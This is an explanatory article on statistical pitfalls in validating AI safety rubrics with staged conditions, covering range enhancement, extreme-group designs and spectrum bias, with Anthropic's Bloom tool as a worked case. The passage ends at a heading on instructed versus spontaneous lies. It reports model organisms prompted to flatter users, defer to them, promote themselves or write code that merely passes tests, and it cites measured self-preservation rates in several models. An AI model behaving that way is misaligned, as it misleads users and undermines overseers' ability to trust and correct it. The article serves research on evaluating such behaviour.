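# Statistical pitfalls in validating AI safety rubrics with manipulated experimental conditions

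## How a safety rubric is validated with designed conditions

A safety rubric is a list of items that a judge uses to score an AI system's behaviour. Items might cover whether the system warned the user about a risk it had noticed, or whether it stayed within its permissions. The judge may be a person or, increasingly, a second language model. The judge reads a transcript, the full record of one interaction (instructions, messages and any commands the system ran), and gives each item a numerical score. Developers use these scores to compare models and to decide whether a change in training helped, and sometimes cite them as evidence that a system is fit for release.

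Those uses only make sense if the scores track an outcome outside the rubric, which is the behaviour the rubric should predict, such as the share of transcripts containing a harmful action. Validation tests whether scores and outcome are associated, how closely, and for which systems. The last question is easy to neglect. A researcher usually wants conclusions about a target population of models, prompts and uses, such as next year's coding assistants used by ordinary customers, but the transcripts in the study are almost never a random sample from that population.

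### Why researchers stage the behaviour

Harm is rare in ordinary transcripts, so a study that scored them and checked whether the low-scoring ones contained more harm would need a very large sample. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and worked out what some benchmark figures would mean in real traffic. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 97.8 per cent of one benchmark's self-harm requests, and about 5 in every 10,000 real chatbot queries fall into that category. Multiplying 0.022 by 0.0005 gives roughly one unrefused self-harm request per 90,000 queries, so a researcher who wanted fifty such cases would have to collect about 4.5 million queries. This rough estimate assumes that real requests are about as easy to refuse as the benchmark's, but even if unrefused requests were ten times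 as common, the researcher would need about 450,000 queries.

Nobody knows the true rate of most misbehaviour, so a measured rate can't be checked against it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025), a report on an Anthropic tool that generates and scores test conversations for one chosen behaviour, describes this lack of ground truth as a key challenge in interpreting the tool's main figures.

Researchers therefore induce the behaviour. They set up several conditions and collect many transcripts under each. A condition might be a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) or a fine-tuned model (one that has had additional training). A model deliberately prompted or trained to show a known behaviour is called a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Researchers who use one have at least a strong expectation about which transcripts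 should score badly.

Designed conditions can show whether changing a behaviour changes the rubric's score, which is hard to establish by observing ordinary traffic. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that studies of how scores respond to experimental manipulation are probably more illuminating than the correlations on which test developers had mostly relied. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, similarly holds that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in the attribute produce changes in the score. To test that causal link, a manipulation must change the behaviour and little else. An instruction to misbehave rarely does this, because it also tends to change the model's tone, answer length and word choice, any of which may explain the difference in scores.

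### Correlation, AUC and reliability

The usual summary of such a study is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two measurements move together. The Pearson correlation works on the measurements themselves. For rubric scores x and outcomes y, with averages x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

In a Pearson correlation, each case contributes the product of its distances from the two averages, so a case far from average on both measurements counts for much more than one near the middle. The Spearman correlation replaces every measurement with its rank and then applies the same formula. If there are no ties, it reduces to 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where n is the number of cases and d is the difference between a case's two ranks. Ranks suit rubric scores because the step from 2 to 3 may not mean as much as the step from 4 to 5. Psychometricians call the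 correlation between a test score and an outcome a validity coefficient.

When the outcome for each transcript is yes or no, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores worse than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. Suppose lower scores are worse, two bad transcripts score 2 and 4, and three good ones score 3, 5 and 5. The bad transcript scores lower in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is what chance would give, and the maximum is 1, when every bad transcript scores worse than every good one.

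Percentage agreement is a worse guide than either, especially when there are few bad cases. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a trial in which a small language model judged 54 answers, seven of which broke the policy. A judge that always wrote "compliant" would have been right on 47 of the 54, or 87 per cent, with an AUC of 0.5. The real judge's agreement with the author's labels was at or near this baseline for most of the qualities it scored.

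Reliability is a separate matter: it is how far a score stays the same across repeat scorings, or between judges, when nothing relevant has changed. Gupta and colleagues had several models score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal. A judge that scores consistently can still be wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes reliability thresholds of 0.70 and 0.80 for evaluations of AI agents, but warns that they could become boxes to tick, since passing one only makes a score interpretable. It also cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of language models' replies on mental health. Their intraclass correlation, a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement, was between 0.087 and 0.295. Because experts can disagree this much, human labels are not automatically the truth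 that a judge should match.

Low reliability also limits validity. If the errors in the score and in the outcome are independent, the correlation between score and outcome cannot on average exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For a rubric with reliability 0.80 and an outcome with reliability 0.50, that limit is about 0.63.

### What different kinds of evidence support

Validity is harder to define, because several different kinds of study are called validation. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out much of the vocabulary that psychologists still use. In a concurrent study, the researcher gives the test, independently measures the outcome on the same subjects at about the same time, and computes the correlation. In a predictive study, the researcher measures the outcome later. (Psychometricians call the outcome the "criterion",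 a word that in AI work can also mean a line of a rubric.) For a safety rubric, concurrent evidence might come from comparing the judge's scores with experts' ratings of harm in the same transcripts. Predictive evidence would come from scoring a model before release and counting incidents afterwards.

To gather known-groups evidence, the researcher picks groups that ought to differ on the test and checks that they do. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a scale for attitudes toward the church, which its developers tried out on church members and on people who did not attend. If the two groups had scored alike, the scale's validity would have been in serious doubt. A difference in scores is weaker evidence in the scale's favor, since churchgoers differ from other people in many ways and a scale that measured, say, conventionality might separate them just as well. Cronbach and Meehl also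 warn that too close a match between score and group is a bad sign. The groups' scores should overlap, and an intelligence-test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect. By the same reasoning, a rubric item that sorts transcripts perfectly by system prompt may only be detecting which system prompt was used.

Studies with designed conditions are hard to place among these types. They produce a correlation between scores and an outcome, as concurrent studies do, but most of the variation in both comes from the researcher's choice of conditions. The correlation therefore largely shows that groups built to differ did differ, which is known-groups evidence. Reading it as an ordinary validity coefficient overstates the strength of that evidence.

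A judge can look much stronger when tested on designed conditions than when compared with expert ratings. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes an audit of chatbots in simulated conversations with psychologically vulnerable users. The automated safety judge distinguished curated high-risk conversations from low-risk ones with a median AUC of 0.98, but its scores correlated only 0.49 with 488 ratings of single chatbot turns by 27 clinicians. The two statistics are on different scales, and part of the gap arises because one turn holds less information than a whole conversation and because noise in the clinicians' ratings limits how high the correlation can be. The judge also agreed better with a psychiatrist who scored entire conversations, with an intraclass correlation of 0.73. Still, a reader who saw only the 0.98 would badly overestimate how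 well the judge's scores match expert opinion on individual cases.

Most researchers who measure with language models use only one kind of validation evidence. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers from leading social science journals. The papers reported no validation for 8 of the tasks. Of the other 42, 28 had only one kind of evidence, and comparison with existing labels was by far the most common kind.

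No amount of such evidence makes a rubric valid in general. For Messick, validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and the actions people base on them, not to the test itself. Michael Kane, another psychometrician, turned this idea into a procedure of writing out every inference that leads from the observed score to the decision, then testing each one. A rubric can be sound for detecting that someone has prompted a model to commit sabotage but useless for choosing between two careful commercial models. Lin similarly argues that changing the respondent changes what a score could mean, which matters when researchers validate a rubric on one model and then apply it to another.

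Safety researchers most want to infer how a model will behave in deployment from how it behaves in tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for this inference: a sample large enough to distinguish signal from noise, test inputs that represent those in deployment, and results that generalize beyond the particular stimuli tested. Researchers who design the conditions choose to give up representative inputs so that they can observe the behaviour at all.

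### Bloom as a worked case

Bloom's validation illustrates this trade-off, and its developers reported enough detail for others to assess it. Bloom takes a description of a behaviour and generates scenarios that might elicit it. One model then simulates the user and any software tools while the target model responds, and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

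For the known-groups test, Gupta and colleagues took ten quirks from earlier work, such as flattering the user or treating inanimate objects as if they had moral worth, and wrote each into a system prompt. They ran 50 conversations with each of these model organisms and 50 with its baseline, an ordinary model without the prompt, and repeated this three times. The test distinguished nine of the ten organisms from their baselines. The gaps varied in the rates Anthropic published when it announced the tool. Defending objects rose from near zero in the baseline to about 70 per cent in the model organism, deferring to users from near zero to about 44 per cent, and writing code that merely satisfies the test cases from about 39 to about 87 per cent.

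The baseline and the organism did not separate on self-promotion. When Bloom had example transcripts to work from, the baseline's rate was about 65 per cent and the organism's about 57. The team read the transcripts and found that the baseline did promote itself about as often as the model instructed to do so. The scores were therefore probably right, and the assumption that the two models would differ was wrong. The outcome has to come from what the model did, because a condition's label only records what the researcher asked for. Transcripts are also worth reading when a comparison succeeds, even though a good result gives no reason to look, because a gap in scores can come from something other than the intended behaviour.

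The researchers also hid the organism's system prompt from the judge and from the model that played the user. Otherwise the judge could have scored the instruction instead of the behaviour, and the separation would have meant very little. They used the same description of each quirk to instruct the organism and to tell Bloom what to look for, so the organisms were acting out the wording the judge scored them on. The baseline was Claude Sonnet 4, or Claude Sonnet 3.7 for quirks that Sonnet 4 was already known to have. Both choices are sensible for a first check, but both probably widen the gap between the organisms and the baseline.

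The nine separations show that Bloom's scores respond to a behaviour when a model is instructed to show it. This is a necessary test, but it doesn't establish whether Bloom can rank two ordinary models that differ slightly, which is probably what most of its users want to know. In Anthropic's comparison of 16 models, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 had a self-preservation rate of 0.85 and Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of 0.82. Comparing a model instructed to flatter with its baseline provides no evidence about whether that difference is real.

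Gupta and colleagues also gathered concurrent evidence on the judge alone. They labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 judge models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human labels, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest correlation, at 0.23. The evidence therefore supports one judge with one set of instructions, and a user who plugs a different model into Bloom cannot assume a correlation of 0.86. The team had refined the judge's instructions in response to failures it saw in the two Claude models, and says this probably helped those models. The sample is also small, so a rough 95 per cent interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92.

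The researchers picked the 40 transcripts from across the whole range of scores, and the judge and humans agreed best at the two ends. Gupta and colleagues regard the ends as the part that matters, since they mostly use the scores with a threshold. That is only partly right, because the threshold is 7, where their middle band (4 to 6) meets their high band (7 to 10). If the judge gives a transcript a 7 and a person gives it a 6, the elicitation rate changes. This hardly matters for a model whose transcripts nearly all score close to 1 or 10, but for a model whose typical transcript is borderline, the 0.86 probably overstates how well the judge agrees with humans.

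Neither test measured predictive validity. The human labels came from the same simulated conversations as the judge's scores, and the validation included no data on what any model later did with real users and working tools.

### An imagined study

Suppose a team has written a 20-item rubric for a coding agent, a model that runs commands on a computer. Each item is scored from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. The team writes five system prompts, ranging from strict safety instructions to an instruction to misbehave, and collects 200 transcripts under each. The same language model scores every transcript on the 20 items and decides whether the agent took a harmful action. The outcome is the share of transcripts without a harmful action, so higher is better for both the rubric scores and the outcome.

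The team averages each item within each condition and correlates the five averages with the five outcomes. The best item is "asks before doing something it cannot undo":

| System prompt | Average item score | Share without a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Strict safety instructions | 4.3 | 0.99 |
| Brief safety reminder | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| No mention of safety | 3.8 | 0.94 |
| Pressure to finish at any cost | 3.2 | 0.80 |
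| Instruction to misbehave | 2.3 | 0.30 |

The averages of the two columns are 3.4 and 0.80. The products of each pair's distances from these averages add up to 0.777, and the squared distances add up to 2.22 and 0.3346, so the Pearson correlation is 0.777 / √(2.22 × 0.3346), or 0.90. The Spearman correlation happens to be the same. Only the brief reminder and the prompt with no mention of safety are out of order, so Σd² is 2 and the formula gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

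The 0.90 correlation can mislead in four ways if the team uses it to claim that this item predicts harmful behaviour in its target population. The instruction to misbehave spreads the item scores and harm verdicts much more widely than ordinary use would, and a wider spread raises a correlation even if the item is no better at telling ordinary transcripts apart. The team averaged the 1,000 transcripts into five points, which can easily fall near a line by luck. The same judge produced both the scores and the verdicts, so any bias that affects both will look like prediction. And 0.90 is the highest of twenty correlations, so the item probably owes some of its lead to chance.

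## How extreme conditions raise a correlation

A correlation depends on how widely the scores vary as well as on how the score and the outcome are related. Take the item "asks before doing something it cannot undo" from the imagined study of a coding agent, and suppose that in ordinary use nine transcripts in ten score 5 on it and the rest score 4. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is then 0.3. Suppose the outcome is a rating of how safely the agent acted, and each extra point on the item goes with one extra point on this rating. Everything else that affects the rating, such as task difficulty, adds variation with a standard deviation of about 0.95. If the sources of variation are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up, so the item accounts for 0.09 of a total variance of 1.00. The correlation is the square root of that share, 0.30.

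The researcher then adds system prompts that produce very reckless and very careful transcripts, which raises the item's standard deviation to 1.5. The item now contributes 2.25 to the rating's variance, everything else still contributes 0.91, and the correlation rises to √(2.25/3.16), or 0.84. A one-point difference on the item still corresponds to a one-point difference in the rating, and predictions of the rating from the item are still typically off by about 0.95.

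The one-for-one figure is the regression slope, the average change in the outcome per point of score. It is in raw units, so it can stay the same when the spread of the data changes. A correlation is what Vanhove (2017), in *Abandoning standardised effect sizes and opening up other roads to power*, calls a standardised measure, because it expresses an effect relative to the variance in the data.

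### The range formula

When a study sample has more spread than the target population, psychometricians speak of range enhancement. When it has less, they speak of range restriction. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, measures both with a single ratio, u, which is the standard deviation of the scores in the study divided by their standard deviation in the target population. If r is the correlation in the target population, the correlation in the study is

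R = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

To derive the formula from the reasoning above, we can rescale the score and the outcome so that each has a standard deviation of 1 in the target population. The slope is then r, and the score leaves a variance of 1 − r² unexplained. In the study, the score's standard deviation is u, so its contribution to the outcome has a standard deviation of ru, and the outcome's total variance is r²u² + 1 − r².

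A transcript-level correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.69 at u = 3 and 0.84 at u = 5. Swapping R and r and replacing u with 1/u gives the reverse conversion. A correlation of 0.90 in a study with u = 5 corresponds to 0.38 in the target population.

The formula applies to correlations across individual transcripts, so the team in the imagined study can't apply it to its correlation of 0.90, which was computed from five condition averages. Averaging 200 transcripts per condition reduces the unexplained variance from 0.91 to 0.91/200, or less than 0.005. In the example above, condition averages with a standard deviation of only 0.3, no more spread out than ordinary transcripts, would already correlate 0.98 with the average outcomes. That increase comes from averaging rather than from a wider range, so a range correction would not remove it. The team should first compute the correlation across its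 1,000 transcripts.

Reliability also rises with spread. If the judge's errors stay the same size, a reliability of ρ in the target population becomes 1 − (1 − ρ)/u² in the study, according to *Direct Selection*. A judge with a mediocre reliability of 0.50 on ordinary transcripts would reach 0.94 at u = 3. A team that checks its judge only on staged conditions will therefore probably overestimate the judge's consistency in ordinary use.

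### Choosing cases from the two ends

Psychologists encountered this effect long ago in a design called the extreme groups approach. The researcher measures many people on one variable, then measures a second variable only in the highest and lowest scorers. Fowler's *Using the Extreme Groups Strategy When Measures Are Not Normally Distributed* recommends this design when the first measurement is cheap and the second is complex and expensive. A safety team would be using the same design if a judge model scored thousands of transcripts and experts then read only the best and worst.

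Choosing more extreme scorers makes the two groups differ more but leaves fewer scorers in each. In 1961 Leonard Feldt calculated the best group size for normally distributed measurements and a test that compares the two groups' averages. Power, the chance of detecting a relation that exists, was greatest with 25 to 27 per cent of the sample in each group, and this share hardly changed with the strength of the relation. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues note in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (2005), the standard critique of the method, that the same figure had come up decades earlier in work on choosing test items, which is close to what rubric developers do. They also describe Edward Alf and Norman Abrahams's 1975 finding that correlating the actual scores within the extreme groups gives more power than comparing the two averages.

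One hundred cases drawn from the top and bottom quarters have about as much power as 186 drawn at random, calculated with a formula that Preacher and colleagues take from Alf and Abrahams. More extreme selection increases power further. De Haas (2018), in *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources*, simulated a study in which the researcher gives 180 people a cheap behavioural test and scans the brains of the 15 highest and 15 lowest scorers. When the true correlation was 0.30, those 30 scans detected it more than 85 per cent of the time. Matching that rate took about 100 scans of randomly chosen people. De Haas estimated the extra cost at 1,200 euros for the screening and 22,680 euros for the additional scans.

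Using extreme cases does not by itself create a correlation where none exists. When de Haas set the true correlation to zero, the average estimate stayed at zero and the false-alarm rate stayed at 5 per cent. The range formula likewise gives an R of zero whenever r is zero. Extreme cases are an efficient way to test whether a relation exists at all.

Extreme groups are a poor way to measure how strong a correlation is. By the range formula, de Haas's selection would raise a true correlation of 0.30 to about 0.51, and de Haas says that the method inflates real effects and does not suit precise estimates of their size. Feldt also worried in 1961 that researchers would be tempted to exaggerate trivial results. Preacher and colleagues add that researchers should not compare correlations from extreme groups with one another or pool them in a meta-analysis.

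However, the inflation that worried these psychologists was mild by the standards of AI safety studies. Keeping the outer quarters of a normal distribution gives a u of 1.36, which raises a correlation of 0.30 to 0.39. In *A latent variable model approach to estimating systematic bias*, Hauner, Zinbarg and Revelle (2013) interpreted the simulations by Preacher and colleagues as showing that correlations were inflated by between 0 and about 0.13. To reach a u of 3 by selection alone, a researcher would have to keep only the most extreme 0.7 per cent of cases, and to reach a u of 5, only one or two in a million. A system prompt can produce that much spread in an afternoon by eliciting transcripts that would almost never occur in ordinary use.

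Preacher and colleagues suspected that their warning also applied to experiments. In their example, a researcher compares no distraction with high distraction, so any standardised effect describes those two levels and may not hold for others. They left the matter to future research, but their example closely resembles a comparison of two system prompts.

Their advice for people who do use extreme groups carries over to rubric studies:

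- Use the full range of cases by default, and give a reason for departing from it.
- Keep the scores as scores. Recoding them as "high" and "low" throws away information and power.
- Do not collect the full range and then discard the middle. This saves nothing, because the researcher has already paid for the data, and it usually lowers power.
- Report slopes in raw units, which stay unbiased if the relation is a straight line.

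When a team drops transcripts that its judges found ambiguous, agreement and correlation will both rise, but they will leave out the cases in which users most need help.

A milder approach is to oversample one part of the range while keeping the rest. Hauner and colleagues simulated a rare outcome that affected 5 per cent of people, and drew from the top quarter of a predictor at four or eight times the normal rate. The estimated effects fell only slightly. These effects were regression coefficients in raw units, which theory expects to hold steady, so the result offers limited reassurance for rubric studies that report correlations. Gary McClelland and Charles Judd warned in 1993 that oversampling extremes seriously inflates R², which is the square of the correlation when there is one predictor.

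### What a correction assumes

When the inflation follows a formula, a researcher can sometimes undo it. *Direct Selection* uses data on Americans who had taken both the SAT and the ACT, two college admissions tests. Their scores on the two tests correlated 0.66. Among people with an SAT score above 1,200, the correlation was only 0.43, with a u of 0.51. The range formula corrects 0.43 to 0.68, close to the full group's 0.66.

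Most of the evidence for such corrections comes from restricted samples like this one. Karl Pearson published the formula in 1903, and it also applies to samples with too much spread, but Preacher and colleagues had seen no recent extreme-groups study that used it. *Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021), a guide for the US Air Force, gives an invented example. A student surveys 253 employees about their supervisors, keeps the top and bottom fifths on agreeableness, and finds that agreeableness correlates 0.53 with the quality of the working relationship. The correction lowers this to 0.27.

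That drop is larger than the selection alone can explain. Lowering the correlation from 0.53 to 0.27 takes a u of about 2.2. Keeping only the top and bottom fifths of a normal distribution gives a u of about 1.5, which would lower 0.53 only to 0.39. The rest of the drop would have to come from comparing the employees with a less varied reference group, so the choice of reference group can matter as much as the selection. Carretta and Ree's rule is that the reference group should be the one the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. They give the example of a law school that wrongly used national test norms instead of its own applicants. For a rubric meant for coding assistants, the right reference group is transcripts from coding assistants in ordinary use. A broad collection of chatbot conversations would give the wrong u.

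The correction also depends on three assumptions about the data, and designed conditions put all of them under strain.

One assumption is that the relation between score and outcome is a straight line. In the imagined study, the share of transcripts without a harmful action rises from 0.30 to 0.80 as the average item score goes from 2.3 to 3.2, or 0.56 per point. From 3.2 to 4.3 it rises by only 0.17 per point. Some flattening is inevitable, since a share cannot exceed 1. If the team leaves out the condition that instructs agents to misbehave, the slope across the condition averages falls from 0.35 to 0.13 and their correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.72. That condition largely determines both the slope and the correlation, even though the team cares about ordinary agents, which are at the other end of the range.

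The correction also assumes that the unexplained variation is equally large at every score. Yes-or-no outcomes almost always violate this assumption. When a proportion p of transcripts contains harm, the variance of the verdict is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 under the strict safety instructions and 0.21 under the instruction to misbehave. For a rare yes-or-no outcome, a corrected correlation is at best a rough guide.

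The remaining assumption is the hardest to satisfy. The researcher must have selected cases on the score alone, so that the spread of the outcome changed only through the score. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated a violation of this assumption. Two tests correlated 0.50 in 1,000 simulated cases. Among the half with the highest total on the two tests, the correlation fell to 0.05, because a person with a low score on one test needed a high score on the other to be selected. The standard correction raised the correlation only to 0.07 because it assumed the wrong selection process. A correction that modelled the selection properly recovered the 0.50.

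Selecting extreme cases can create a correlation between unrelated variables, and the standard correction for range enhancement may not remove it. Suppose a rubric score and an outcome are unrelated and normally distributed. A researcher puts them on the same scale, adds them, and keeps the transcripts with totals in the top and bottom quarters because they look clearly good or clearly bad. The correlation among those transcripts is 0.30, and the standard correction lowers it only to 0.25, although the true correlation is zero. A curated test set of obvious cases can easily have this defect, since people who pick out obvious cases tend to look at both how the system talked and what it did.

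### When the instruction causes both

Even there, the transcripts existed before anyone selected them. Similarly, *Extreme Groups Designs* (Preacher, 2015) points out that researchers using extreme groups measure participants on the first variable and do not assign them to it. A person who scores high on anxiety was anxious before the study began. An instruction to misbehave, by contrast, causes the low score, and it may also cause the harmful action through a route unrelated to what the item measures.

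Consider an item that rewards cautious wording, scored yes or no. A team collects 200 transcripts under an ordinary system prompt and 200 under a prompt that tells the agent to be reckless. The reckless prompt makes the agent talk less cautiously and also makes it do more harm, but under either prompt the wording gives no clue to the harm:

| System prompt | Wording | Transcripts | With a harmful action |
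|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cautious | 180 | 9 (5%) |
| Ordinary | Not cautious | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Reckless | Cautious | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Reckless | Not cautious | 180 | 144 (80%) |

Across all 400 transcripts, the correlation between cautious wording and the absence of harm is 0.61, which makes the item look useful. Harm appears in 25 of the 200 transcripts with cautious wording (12.5 per cent) and in 145 of the 200 without it (72.5 per cent). But if ordinary use resembles the ordinary prompt, the correlation in ordinary use is zero.

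The usual remedies do not correct this result. The item's standard deviation is 0.5 in the study and 0.3 under the ordinary prompt, so u is 1.67, and the range formula lowers the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.42, although the true value is zero. The slope is also misleading, because cautious wording goes with a 60-point drop in the rate of harm in the pooled data and no drop in ordinary use. Selecting existing cases on the score alone leaves the slope of a straight-line relation unbiased, but a manipulation that moves both variables can distort it. De Haas's safeguard fails too, because the study found a large correlation where the true one is zero. Collecting more transcripts would only make that correlation more statistically significant.

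Carretta and Ree also list a formula by N. Dale Bryant and Satish Gokhale for selection on an unknown third variable. It uses the spread of the outcome as well as that of the score. When the spreads have grown instead of shrunk, the formula becomes r = Ruv − √[(u² − 1)(v² − 1)], where v is the outcome's ratio. This can work if the third variable changes only the averages of the two measurements. In the example, the reckless prompt also changes how much the harm varies within a condition, and the formula gives −0.42 when the true correlation is zero. The other respectable correction gives 0.42.

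If the range formula's assumptions hold, the outcome's spread grows by a factor of √(1 − r² + r²u²), which is never more than u, the factor by which the score's spread grows. Here the outcome's standard deviation grew from 0.22 to 0.49, a factor of 2.3, while the score's grew by a factor of only 1.67. No value of r could produce that pattern, so unless it is due to sampling error, at least one assumption is false. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the assumptions hold, since a prompt that changed the wording a lot and the harm only slightly would also pass.

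An agent's reckless wording can help predict reckless behavior even if it doesn't cause that behavior. This holds in any population where recklessness varies as it did in the study, such as one in which some customers write prompts like the reckless one. It fails where the common cause of the wording and the behavior is absent or nearly constant, as when a company compares two assistants that nobody has told to misbehave. Researchers can't tell from the staged correlation which kind of population the rubric will be used on.

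Most real items probably fall between the extremes. Asking before deleting files plausibly prevents some harm, and an instruction to misbehave also causes harm in other ways, so the pooled correlation reflects both effects. The team can separate them by changing only the behaviour that the item scores. One prompt might ask only for cautious wording, and another only for a question before each irreversible command. If the scores rise and the rate of harm does not change, the behaviour does not itself prevent harm, and any correlation must come from something else that affects both. The team can also check the correlation among transcripts collected under the same prompt, because differences in instruction cannot contribute to it.

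### Choosing conditions and reporting the spread

Extremes remain useful for finding out whether a rubric responds to anything. A pilot study with a strict prompt and a reckless one is a sensible start, but problems arise if no further study follows. *Representative and Efficient Designs* (McClelland, 1999), an essay on choosing cases for studies of human judgment, explains that points at the two ends of the range are best for estimating the slope of a straight line but can't distinguish that line from a curve that passes through the same ends. Researchers need points in the middle to tell the two apart. De Haas similarly found that spreading cases evenly over the range worked better than random sampling for distinguishing straight from curved relations.

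For a rubric, this means adding graded conditions between the extremes, such as prompts that mention a deadline, then stress it, then offer a reward for meeting it. Several mild steps also show whether the score changes at all within the range where ordinary systems differ. They don't remove the common cause, because each step may still change wording and harm together.

The extremes should be plausible. McClelland gives the example of a study of how professors weigh test scores against grades in graduate admissions. Statistically, the most informative applicant would have a perfect test score and a grade average of zero, but no such applicant exists. McClelland recommends using only cases that a representative sample shows to be possible, or adding a few realistic extremes to such a sample. In the imagined study, a hurried customer might well write "finish at any cost". A plain instruction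 to misbehave is much rarer, and a team that includes one should report the results with and without it.

To estimate u, the team needs only rubric scores from ordinary transcripts, produced by the same judge with the same instructions. It doesn't need to know the outcomes, so this is practical even when harm is very rare. A couple of hundred transcripts will often be enough to estimate the ordinary standard deviation to within 10 or 20 per cent. If every ordinary transcript scores 5 on an item, the team can stop there, because the item cannot distinguish between them, however well it did on the staged ones.

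The report should then give the standard deviation of the scores in both samples, and of the outcome too if anyone has measured it in ordinary use. It should also give the slope in raw units alongside the correlation, because "0.17 fewer harmful transcripts per point between scores of 3.2 and 4.3" is much more useful to a reader than a correlation of 0.90. McClelland describes other ways to get results that apply to ordinary cases, such as fitting a model to the designed conditions and applying it to a representative sample, or giving more weight to the more typical observations. Hauner and colleagues note that statisticians disagree about using such weights. Neither method helps if an instruction caused both the score and the outcome.

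Often a team has no ordinary transcripts, perhaps because the product has not launched. It can still show how much its result depends on u. Researchers who study admissions tests face a similar problem, since they disagree about how large a correction their data need. *Validity of constructed-response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled 100 uncorrected correlations and then worked out what increases of 30 and 70 per cent would mean in practice. For a rubric the adjustment goes downward, and a small table is enough:

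| Correlation among staged transcripts | If u = 2 | If u = 3 | If u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

These figures depend on the assumptions of the range formula, so where an instruction may have changed the outcome directly, even the lowest of them could be too high. The formula applies to both ends of a confidence interval as well as to the estimate. At u = 5, an interval from 0.85 to 0.93 becomes one from 0.31 to 0.45. Suppose a team will use an item only if it correlates at least 0.40 with harm in ordinary transcripts. An item at 0.70 in the staged study passes if u is 2 and fails if u is 3, so the team needs to score some ordinary transcripts before deciding whether to use it.

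## Whether results from staged behaviour hold for unprompted behaviour

The AUC can look safer than a correlation, because it uses only the order of the scores and does not change with the share of bad cases in the sample. It does change with how bad those cases are. Suppose the scores of good and bad transcripts both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the two averages lie d standard deviations apart. If a researcher draws one transcript from each group at random, the gap between their scores has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. The bad transcript therefore scores worse with probability

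AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. A separation of 3 standard deviations gives an AUC of 0.98, and a separation of 0.5 gives 0.64. The same rubric and judge could produce the first figure on transcripts from a strict prompt and an instruction to misbehave, and the second on transcripts from ordinary use.

That example assumes that unprompted misbehaviour is a weaker form of the staged kind. But instructing a model to misbehave may produce a different kind of misbehaviour, and then the staged result may not apply to unprompted misbehaviour at all. To find out, researchers have to test the same instrument on both, which a few groups have done, mostly with lie detectors.

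### Spectrum bias in medical tests

In medicine, this problem is usually called spectrum bias, and David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described it in 1978. In a case-control study of a diagnostic test, the researcher recruits people known to have the disease and, separately, people known not to have it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the patients tend to be the sickest and the controls the healthiest. This inflates the test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). A cohort study avoids this by recruiting patients and controls together, for example by enrolling everyone who arrives with the same symptom.

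The same article cites a 1999 review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 accuracy studies, in which case-control designs overstated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold compared with cohort designs. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among sick people divided by the odds among healthy people. A test that correctly identifies 80 per cent of sick people and 80 per cent of healthy people has a ratio of 16. Tripling the ratio to 48 makes both percentages appear to be 87.

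The closest parallel to a staged safety study comes from policing. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* discusses the Bigelow study, a laboratory experiment on police examiners who judge whether someone has taken drugs. The researchers created the condition by giving volunteers a drug, much as a safety team induces a behaviour with a system prompt. For every drug tested at more than one dose, the examiners were less accurate at the lower dose. The study's highlighted accuracy figures came from doses three and six times the usual prescription.

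The bias is common but does not always occur. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a meta-analysis, found similar accuracy after dropping four studies that had recruited separate control groups. But only five studies remained, and the interval for sensitivity ran from 0.59 to 0.92, so a sizeable bias could have gone undetected.

A change in sensitivity also matters more for some purposes than for others. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between kinds of patient a "spectrum effect". They call it a bias when it also changes how much a test result should alter a doctor's estimate of how likely the patient is to be ill.

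### Instructed and spontaneous lies

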